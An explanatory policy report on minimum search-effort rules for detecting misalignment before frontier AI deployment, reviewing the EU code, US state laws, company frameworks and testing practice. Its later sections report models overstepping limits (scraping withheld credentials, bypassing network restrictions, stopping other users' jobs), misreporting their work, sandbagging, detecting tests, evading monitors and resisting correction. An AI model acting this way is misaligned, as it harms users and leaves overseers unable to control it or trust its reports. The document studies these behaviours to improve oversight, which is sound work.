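# Minimum search-effort requirements for finding misalignment before frontier AI models are deployed

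## What is a minimum search-effort requirement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A minimum search-effort requirement obliges the developer of an advanced AI model to look for misalignment, to a stated depth, before deploying the model. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or act in ways that its developer and users did not intend. The requirement applies whether or not anyone already suspects a problem. It is meant to address a gap in a common kind of safety promise, under which a developer must take burdensome measures once it has evidence of danger. A developer that searches little will seldom have such evidence, and so may have to do little under the promise.

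### The basic terms

OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* describes a case of misalignment. A user told an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. Such a mistake doesn't require a hostile purpose, and much misalignment is even more mundane. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, downplay problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not.

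The most serious kind of misalignment is a lasting objective that is incompatible with human control. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that current studies have not demonstrated such an objective in any deployed frontier model. In staged tests, however, models have hidden capabilities, degraded oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach their goals. This range of severity matters when writing a search rule because sloppy work shows up in ordinary use, while a concealed aim might be found only if somebody looks for it.

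A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. GPT-6.2 Astra is an example from late 2026. Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI describing Astra and its sibling Sol as the most capable models the company had released for cybersecurity tasks. Deployment means putting a model to use, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats its internal and external stages separately. For example, a company deploys a new model internally when its own engineers let the model write code on company servers, and externally when it sells access to the model through a chat application.

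A misalignment search is any deliberate investigation meant to find misalignment in a model, and an organised one is called an alignment audit. A small example of a misalignment search is a test built around a broken search tool, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied an earlier model, lists among its checks for deception of users.

The promises described above are called if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines them as commitments that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to meet that condition. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. Such promises are common in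 the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment.

Most of the triggers in those policies are capabilities, but misalignment can also be a trigger. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, describes a hypothetical commitment that a company could have made in 2020 to pause development if an AI showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. How thoroughly a developer searches matters more with this kind of trigger. A developer sells capabilities, so it has commercial reasons to find out what its model can do, but weaker reasons to find out what the model would do against its users' wishes in some rare situation.

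### How developers search

The scripted behavioural test, a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria for good and bad responses, is the easiest kind of search to repeat. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes one in which the model works on difficult hacking problems and has the chance to exploit a honeypot, or deliberate bait. Scripted tests can be used to compare one model with the next, but they mostly check for faults that somebody has already thought of.

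Automated auditing agents search more widely. A second AI model changes the task or its surroundings, watches how the target model responds, and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI gives its auditors considerable computing power and reports that they have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. How hard an auditor pushes the target depends on its instructions, so two audits of the same length can be quite different searches. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an auditor whose instructions included getting the target to "sneakily sabotage the task" without the user noticing. For a comparison with less pressure, the researchers deleted that line and described the task as a benign evaluation.

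In expert red-teaming, a dedicated team of people tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists the methods as misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. In the Carnegie Endowment account, the team certifies a safeguard as sufficient only if the team's own attempts to bypass it fail.

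Other searches examine a model's training or internal workings rather than its behaviour. A review of training data examines what the developer taught the model and how, because a fault may have a visible cause there. Apollo Research, which audits AI systems, extends this to the design of training in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), including what tendencies a given training process would encourage. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires access to more than the model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research argues that explaining the mechanism behind a model's behaviour gives better guarantees about situations that no test covered.

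Finally, developers can monitor the model as it does real work in a pilot, usually inside the company first. This can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, though OpenAI warns that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that monitors miss some misbehaviour. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog recommends using many largely independent lines of defence, including interpretability audits, red-teaming and early monitoring after release, so that one may catch a fault that another misses. Monitoring after public release is too late to count towards a pre-deployment minimum, but a limited internal pilot could count.

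### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model in which it finds misalignment, and expects the delay to cost it 100, in whatever currency. A search costs 5 and has a 20% chance of finding something. Searching then has an expected cost of

5 + 0.20 × 100 = 25.

Not searching costs nothing until harm occurs.

Only 5 of the expected cost of 25 is for the search itself. The other 20 is the expected cost of finding misalignment, so a grant that paid for the whole search would still leave the developer 20 worse off, on average, for having searched. On these numbers, a more thorough search is even less attractive to the developer, because spending 15 to raise the chance of a finding to 40% would raise the expected cost to 55.

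Economists have studied this problem in product safety. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that does not know how much harm its product will do but can pay to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that learns something bad can keep quiet, because its customers cannot tell whether it is hiding a result or never ran the test. Under mandatory disclosure, it must publish the result and lose sales. Testing is therefore worth less to the firm under mandatory disclosure, so it tests less. An if-then commitment creates the same incentive, except that a bad result delays a release instead of reducing sales.

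Even under mandatory disclosure, firms in the model still have some reason to test, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price and can advertise a good result. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, a duty to disclose would not reduce investigation. That is close to the theoretical case for an effort floor. The main difficulty, they add, is that regulators know too little to control such effort properly.

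*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested a related choice by letting four AI models inspect safety evidence before they acted. All four inspected it every time when doing so carried no penalty or obligation. When they lost 60 points for inspecting, Opus 4.8 still did so in 72% of cases, but GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about a third, and o3 in 18%. A duty to fix whatever they found deterred the models from inspecting mainly when it threatened their payoff from deploying. Language models' behavior in a points game is weak evidence about companies, but the direct penalty for inspecting mattered more in this experiment than the arithmetic above would suggest.

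The numerical example leaves out what a developer gains from finding faults early. It can fix them during training, before customers encounter them, which improves its product and reputation. Some of the harm from a bad release would also fall on the developer. If releasing a model with a fault that the search would have caught costs the developer more than 125 on average (25 divided by 0.20), searching is profitable even without a rule. Harm to outsiders enters that calculation only if liability law or public anger makes it costly for the developer.

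Developers do sometimes search for misalignment and accept the consequences of finding it. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. The same month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, with six reports from the preceding six months. A company that responded only to the numbers in the example would not have withheld the model or set up the scheme.

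Others read the record less kindly. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by a group that tracks corporate AI safety policies, claims a consistent pattern in which commitments give way when they conflict with shipping a model. Its example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose "High" cybersecurity rating should, on the group's reading of OpenAI's policy, have triggered safeguards against misalignment. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, another forum post, blames competition between companies more than bad faith. Pressure can also work quietly inside a well-meaning firm: Apollo Research suggests that internal auditors may go easy on a model because they do not want colleagues to see them as slowing things down. (Apollo sells the alternative, external audits, so it has an interest here.)

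None of this proves that developers search too little. If the incentive argument is right, developers search less than the public would want, but they could still search a good deal. And the fact that one model was withheld doesn't show how thoroughly developers searched the others.

### Duties of effort, detection and outcome

A regulator that wants developers to search harder for misalignment could set an effort rule, which would require them to spend a stated amount on searching or to run stated tests. Similar rules exist for consumer products. Polinsky and Shavell cite American regulations that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, and mattress makers to test fire resistance against a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes. Beyond these minimum tests, manufacturers can decide for themselves whether to test for a heavier rider, a longer fire or toxic smoke.

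In the numerical example, an effort rule changes the developer's choice only if the penalty for skipping the search, multiplied by the chance that an inspector notices, exceeds 25. The developer can also satisfy the rule by spending its 5 on a search with no prospect of finding anything. It then loses 5 in total, compared with 25 for an honest search.

A detection rule is meant to address that loophole by requiring the developer to show that its search can find misalignment when it is there. In the example, it tries to set the 20%, whereas an effort rule sets the 5. One way to show this is to deliberately train a fault into a test model and see whether the searchers find it. A requirement to catch a stated share of such planted faults is a detection floor. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has tested monitoring systems in a similar way, against recorded and simulated incidents. An imperfect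 search is still worth requiring, since finding some flaws reduces risk.

An outcome rule would let a developer deploy a model only if it is safe enough, however much or little the developer searched for misalignment. This targets what the public actually wants and leaves the developer free to find the most efficient way to achieve it. Such a rule works well where an inspector can measure the result, such as a bicycle's stopping distance, but no such measurement exists for misalignment. OpenAI says that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so developers rely on proxies gathered in narrower settings.

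The proxies can mislead systematically. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that tests differ from real use in small ways, such as formatting, available tools or prompt structure. A capable model could detect these differences and behave well only when tested. Behavioural evidence alone then cannot, in general, distinguish that model from one that is aligned everywhere. The two would have the same test record, so an outcome rule that relied on it would pass both. A position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), rates behavioural testing as weak evidence about hidden objectives in particular, and finds that this is where such testing falls furthest short of what regulation assumes can be verified.

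Anthropic's experience shows the difficulty. Its safety policy at the time, since rewritten, committed it to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels for models above a certain capability threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised making this argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, using Claude Opus 4, a model below that threshold. They judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and they called the document a risk report because they did not claim that the risk met any level fixed in advance. Reviewers at Anthropic and at METR endorsed the overall assessment but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. A regulator could use such a judgement but could hardly check it the way it would check a stopping distance.

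An outcome rule on its own also restores the original incentive not to search. If the judgment that a model is safe enough depends on the developer's own evidence, a developer that has found no misalignment can't fail, however little it searched. An outcome rule for misalignment therefore also needs some rule about searching.

An effort floor needs a unit. One option is working days of testing (the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a figure of 20 business days). Others are the number of staff or person-hours, perhaps with a stated level of expertise; a sum of money or a share of the model's development budget; and the computing power for the tests, either as a fixed amount or in proportion to the amount used in training. A floor could instead list the kinds of test that every search must include, with a minimum number of scenarios for each and a stated degree of access to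 the model's internal workings.

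## What do current laws, codes and company commitments require?

Among the main AI safety rules of late 2026, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a minimum search effort. Companies that sign it promise to give their testers adequate time, and the code gives 20 business days as an example. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety practices or submit to an audit. Under company frameworks, companies largely decide for themselves how deeply to search.

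### How the EU code covers misalignment

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil those duties. In the chapter's online edition, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

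The code's general rules make a search for misalignment hard to avoid, though no separate rule requires one. Before putting a model on the market, every signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code gives misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause. For each risk, the company must run tests to assess the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (such as access to tools) "and/or" effects. Because of the "and/or", the code doesn't strictly require a test of propensities for every risk. But the tests must suit the risk, and a company would find it hard to justify assessing loss of control without looking at what the model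 tends to do. The code's list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and collusion with other AI models.

The tests must also include some open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. This partly makes up for the narrowness of scripted tests.

The duty probably doesn't cover all misalignment. A model that hides its aims from its developer clearly bears on loss of control, but one that oversells its work or claims to have finished when it hasn't may not, at least until people depend on its reports to supervise it. A signatory could reasonably argue that the code doesn't oblige it to look for that kind of sloppiness.

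Finding misalignment may also affect a release less than the testing duty suggests. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and for the four named risks they do this by defining risk tiers. The code requires them to define the tiers by capabilities and lets them add propensities. A signatory could therefore test thoroughly for misalignment while using tiers that don't include it. It would still have to take the findings into account, but it would have no stated threshold for when they should stop the release.

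### What the code requires for testing

Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice. This standard becomes stricter as methods improve, even if the code isn't amended. But the code lists particular methods only as examples, including red-teaming, simulations and "model organisms" (test models with planted faults). A company can choose among these or use something else, so the code doesn't require any particular method coverage (the kinds of test that a search must include).

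The code also has rules on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can or will do. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. For a bioweapons risk, a company can roughly judge how much effort is enough by estimating what a capable attacker would manage. A misalignment search has no attacker to match, so the code's instructions to reproduce the conditions of expected use and to reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers are more useful. A company planning to sell a coding agent with access to customers' servers, for example, would have to test it with similar tools and surrounding software.

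Appendix 3.4 calls for testing teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suggests a PhD or three years of relevant work as signs of that expertise. The company must give them adequate staffing, engineering support and computing power, including enough for long runs and repeated tests. It must also give them adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety measures in place. This access could support a white-box search, in which testers examine the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

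The appendix also requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests competently, as appropriate to the risk and to the method and its novelty. It gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. Because this figure is only an example, a company might be able to justify spending a week on rerunning a familiar test on a slightly changed model. A company trying a new way to look for concealed aims might need three months, and couldn't defend a hurried search merely by pointing out that it had lasted 20 business days.

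Even as a guide, the figure is loose. Over 20 business days, two testers supply 40 person-days of work and twenty testers supply 400. The appendix also leaves open whether tests for the four named risks can share the same four weeks. Testing for them one after another would take a company 80 business days. Testing for all four at once would take 20, but the misalignment team might then have to compete with the others for engineers and computing power. The period also includes designing and debugging the tests, so the team might spend only a few of those days testing the model.

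Signatories must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, on the resources they gave their testers, so the regulator will at least learn what each company considered adequate.

### When a company may do without outside testers

Appendix 3.5 requires the model to be tested by independent external evaluators as well as by the company's own staff. The company must also give the external evaluators adequate time, access and resources. There are two exceptions.

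A company may skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2.2, the company must be unable to foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company must also know of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

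The earlier model must also qualify as a standard of safety. It must either have completed the code's full assessment or have already been on the market when the code came out in July 2025, in which case it need not have gone through that assessment. In both cases, the company must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

These conditions work better for dangerous capabilities than for misalignment. Suppose a company retrains a model to persist longer with difficult tasks. The new version gets the same benchmark scores but has become more willing to work around a user's restrictions when they get in its way. The exception doesn't apply if the company knows about this change or could reasonably have foreseen that it would matter. But a company that has barely looked may not know of any relevant difference. A shallow internal search therefore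 makes it easier to avoid an external one, which is the same perverse incentive that if-then commitments create.

The code offers some protection against this. Companies must leave a wide enough safety margin to cover measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge of the earlier model, and they lose the exception if there are other reasonable grounds for concern. Appendix 3.4 has no matching exception for internal testing, although companies needn't repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. The strength of these protections will depend on how sceptically the AI Office treats a company's claim that two models are alike.

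The standard could also drift gradually. The code lets a company disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Once the new model has completed the rest of the assessment, it can become the standard for a later model. Each step might be small, yet the fifth model could differ considerably from the first. If an earlier model loses its status as a safe standard, the company has up to six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

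The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can proceed without outside testing, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risks are acceptable. The code doesn't specify how much to allow. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluators have struggled with money, capacity and access to information, so a company might have trouble finding one.

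### Legal force, and the targets that the drafters dropped

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every company that provides a covered model in the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties and impose fines. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, though doing so is expressly not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that hasn't signed can try to comply in another way.

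If the AI Office learned that a signatory had given its team testing for loss-of-control risk 12 business days, it could not issue a fine simply because 12 is less than 20. It would have to argue that 12 days was too little for that risk and those methods, and that the company had therefore failed in its duties under the Act. The company might reply that it had reused an established set of tests or assigned a very large team. The published figure should still help the regulator, because a company that allows much less than 20 days will find it harder to call its choice normal.

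In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the chairs said that the draft contained no key performance indicators (KPIs) and that none should be expected in the final version. They had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. KPIs are measures a regulator can use to judge whether a company has met a commitment. For a misalignment search, a KPI might be the number of days spent testing or the number of scenarios run.

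Their drafting principles suggest why. The chairs wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, so they tried to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, which are numbers that stand in for what a regulator cares about. The number of scenarios run is one such proxy, and a company can increase it by writing near-copies of one scenario. The chairs also wanted to let companies use less burdensome methods that achieved equal or better safety, and a fixed quantity of testing would have made that harder. Simplicity may also have played a part, since the number of commitments specifically for providers of models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final chapter.

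The same principles also called for measures specific enough that companies would know how to meet them. A rule that requires only "adequate" time gives companies little guidance. The 20-day example looks like a compromise between the two aims, because it gives companies a number to plan around while still allowing the AI Office to find that 20 days was too short.

### American state laws

State laws in the United States rely more on disclosure and auditing. The table lists the main duties relevant to how deeply a developer searches, none of which requires a specific amount of testing.

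| Law | Main duty | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish and implement a safety framework, and report on their risk assessments | To publish |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027, large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | To publish |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028, large developers undergo a yearly independent audit | To be audited |
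| California SB 813 | The state approves expert verification organisations, which developers may choose to hire | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | On auditors only |

SB 53 is the law that most directly concerns a developer's own testing. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company's published framework must explain how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company must also publish reports that summarise its risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. Readers might learn from these reports that a search for misalignment was shallow, but the reporting duty doesn't itself require a more thorough one.

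The law can still turn a company's promise into an obligation. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. A company that promises 30 days of misalignment testing before each release in its framework must therefore do that testing, while a promise of "appropriate" testing leaves much less to enforce. A cautious legal department would prefer the vaguer wording, so this duty might discourage companies from committing to numbers at all.

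The penalties are also modest. While the bill was before the legislature, an amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company that expected a promised search to cost $10 million, including any delay, would save $9 million by breaking the promise, even if it were certain to pay the full penalty. This doesn't count damage to its reputation, which may well be the greater deterrent. The same amendments exempted risk assessments of models used only inside a company from the public disclosure rules, and summaries go to the state in confidence.

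Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check by requiring qualified professionals to audit a large developer's work on catastrophic risk every year, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The yearly schedule doesn't determine how thorough an audit is. Companies can also release more than one model between audits. In 2026 alone, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. An annual audit could examine a company's general procedures without anyone outside the company having examined a particular model before its release.

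California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire one or undergo an audit to release a model in California. The law also doesn't specify how thorough an assessment should be. Organisations that apply for approval propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will consult working groups on standards. That process could produce a depth requirement, but it would apply only to audits that developers had agreed to.

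An earlier version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to agree. If an approved body had certified a model that later injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to the bill's earlier digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This makes an audit less valuable to a developer, but under the earlier version, a certificate based on a weak search could have protected a developer in court.

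AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates the state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An honest and independent auditor is more likely to notice a poor search, but the standards cover the auditor's conduct and don't specify how much testing a developer must do.

Some federal proposals would go further by making outside assessment of the most advanced models compulsory across the country. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a federal discussion draft under which a government centre for AI standards would do most of the licensing. These proposals share a weakness with the Illinois law, because a six-month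 cycle may not line up with a model's release.

### AEF-1 and the terms for outside evaluators

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. The Forum is an association of organisations that test AI. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), its founding members include METR and the research organisation RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

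Such conditions matter because an evaluator with good methods can still search poorly if the developer gives it too little time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to models and demanded results on very short deadlines, which makes it hard for evaluators to reach confident conclusions. A minimum for outside evaluations can help, but it doesn't cover developers' internal searches or apply to developers that never invite outside evaluators. The EU code is broader because it requires adequate resources for both internal and external testers.

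### Company frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to implement the frameworks they publish, so the exact wording of those frameworks has some legal weight. That wording tends to be permissive about the depth of testing. A company's internal team usually assesses what a model can do and then assesses the safeguards, according to a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Outsiders may support either stage "where appropriate". Neither stage is specifically a search for misalignment, although a company could include one in its work on safeguards.

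OpenAI's framework, as it stood in late 2025, let the company decide whether deeper testing was necessary and whether outside testing was practical. The company began with what it called scalable evaluations, and could follow them with a "deep dive" to check the results. A deep dive might include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or an outside assessment, and an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, could request other work. If OpenAI decided that a release warranted deeper testing of certain dangerous capabilities, it would bring in third parties "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for its provisions on third-party replication of its evaluations, partly because OpenAI had not explicitly committed to any such replication.

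These provisions on outside testing concerned dangerous capabilities, so they would not have required an outside search for misalignment even if OpenAI had applied them generously. OpenAI's system cards show that it does search for misalignment, but the search is voluntary, so the company could do less for its next model without breaking a promise.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both set numerical thresholds for how often to test their models. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for a new round of evaluations with every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and every three months of further fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. These rules, which were mainly about dangerous capabilities, limited how far a model could advance between tests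 but didn't set the amount of testing. A company could have complied with either a week of testing or three months. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Like a transparency report under SB 53, a risk report can expose a superficial search to criticism, but it doesn't by itself require a more thorough one.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to employees', which could make deeper outside searches possible. On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask how long a company had searched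 for misalignment and by what methods. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that searched very little could not be taken to court for breaking it.

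## How much searching do developers do before deployment now?

Anthropic spent many hundreds of hours of expert time looking for misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. It had let its staff start using an early version after a dedicated 24-hour check, and found the most worrying behaviour only during that use. OpenAI also tests new models for misalignment before its staff can use them. Both companies search on a large scale, but they report their work in such different units that readers can't tell from the published figures which one searches harder. Practice at Google, Meta and xAI may differ from both.

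### The effort behind Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking, but assessed its alignment as thoroughly as it would for a full public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, gives these amounts for the misalignment search:

| Activity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expert time on the whole assessment | Many hundreds of hours |
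| Transcripts that experts read | Hundreds or thousands |
| Transcripts that targeted tests generated | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
| Training transcripts in the automated review | Several hundred thousand |
| Investigations in the automated behavioural audit | About 2,300 |

A transcript is the record of one conversation or working session. If "many hundreds" of hours means 800, the search would take one person 100 eight-hour days. A team of five could do it in about 20, the number of business days that the EU code gives as an example. That is a serious effort, though a company that can train a frontier model could probably pay for several times as much.

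AI models read most of the transcripts. If the tests generated 100,000 transcripts and experts read 1,000, people read at most 1% of them. Anthropic's ranges are so wide that the true share could be ten times higher or lower.

In the automated audit, two AI investigators each worked through 1,150 written scenarios, looking for bad behaviour in Mythos Preview. An investigation usually contained many conversations. Two models then scored the results: Mythos Preview and a version of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The second scorer helps because a model might score its own behaviour too leniently.

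Opus 4.6 also did the first pass of the training review, summarising the sampled transcripts and rating how surprising or concerning each was. Researchers then read summaries and some of the original transcripts. They found that Mythos Preview had occasionally bypassed network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task.

The search also covered the model's internal activity, its ability to evade safeguards, and its behaviour in trial use by staff and partners. Outside the training review, Anthropic avoided the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios it had used in training. This matters because a model may behave well in a scenario it has practised but badly in a new one.

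These amounts don't measure how well the company did the work. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable ones. Before training, for example, Anthropic checks for tasks that would reward the model for cheating. This check had caught many faults, but Anthropic hadn't measured its effectiveness, and some faulty tasks got through.

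### The 24-hour check before internal use

Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as evaluations during training suggested that a version was ready. That version could then work inside the company's systems through tools such as Claude Code, a coding agent. Mythos Preview's rapid progress during training made Anthropic worry that a misaligned model could act against the company from inside those systems, so it added a 24-hour window in which only a small testing group could use the model.

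Anthropic drew the team from its alignment, interpretability and security staff. They ran roughly a dozen lightweight sets of tests in parallel, including:

- an automated behavioural audit, and a variant in which testers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested;
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards;
- checks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on tests of dangerous capabilities;
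- measurements of how well it could reason without writing out any steps;
- a replay of a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, with monitoring of the model's responses;
- a review of its recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued its own aims. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

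Some results were less comforting. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side-task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which made hidden planning more plausible. And it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

Based on its findings, the team recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February. The leaders seem to have judged the evidence as a whole, since Anthropic describes no score that the model had to reach. The company called the exercise a coarse check on the most acute risks.

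Anthropic doesn't give the size of the team, so the 24 hours can't be converted into person-hours.

### What the check missed

The check missed the most concerning behaviour Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview. This behaviour emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted internal code-related material on a public web page against the user's intent. In several others, it searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.

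Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to finish a user's task, not the pursuit of a hidden goal. It changed the model's training several times in response. Internal use was therefore a productive part of the search, but the company discovered these problems because they happened on its own systems.

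Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed these behaviours. The automated auditor had trouble simulating very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that testers would have needed a large number of transcripts to see them. Only a small group had access to the model, which limited the variety of work it did. Testers also had only 24 hours, which encouraged them to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

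More time would have solved only part of this. With a week instead of a day, the testers could have generated more transcripts and followed up subtler leads, but long sessions would have remained almost as poorly tested because the auditor can't imitate them. The limit on access is even harder to fix, because letting more people use the model creates the risk that the check is meant to control.

Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour during training but couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work. Small-scale use by outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. Finding these problems seems to have taken heavy use on real systems and monitoring good enough to notice them.

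Anthropic still considers the check worth having and plans to repeat it for future models. The theft of a model's weights would be hard to undo, so a day spent testing for it does seem worthwhile, even if it reveals little about rarer problems. After a retrospective, Anthropic said it should rehearse the tests on an earlier version of the model to find technical problems before the testing window opens. It is also investing in tests that use the same software as real coding agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review before internal deployment, which suggests that the practice has continued.

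### Testing of newer models

OpenAI introduced a similar barrier for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model's internal use. The company also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

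A simulation based on real tasks addresses one weakness of Anthropic's 24-hour check, because it covers a wide variety of work without giving the model access to live systems. Its size also makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. But the overview doesn't state how long the testing took or how many staff hours it involved. For example, OpenAI says it carried out "significant investigations" into whether people can monitor Astra's written reasoning, which could mean a week's work or three months'.

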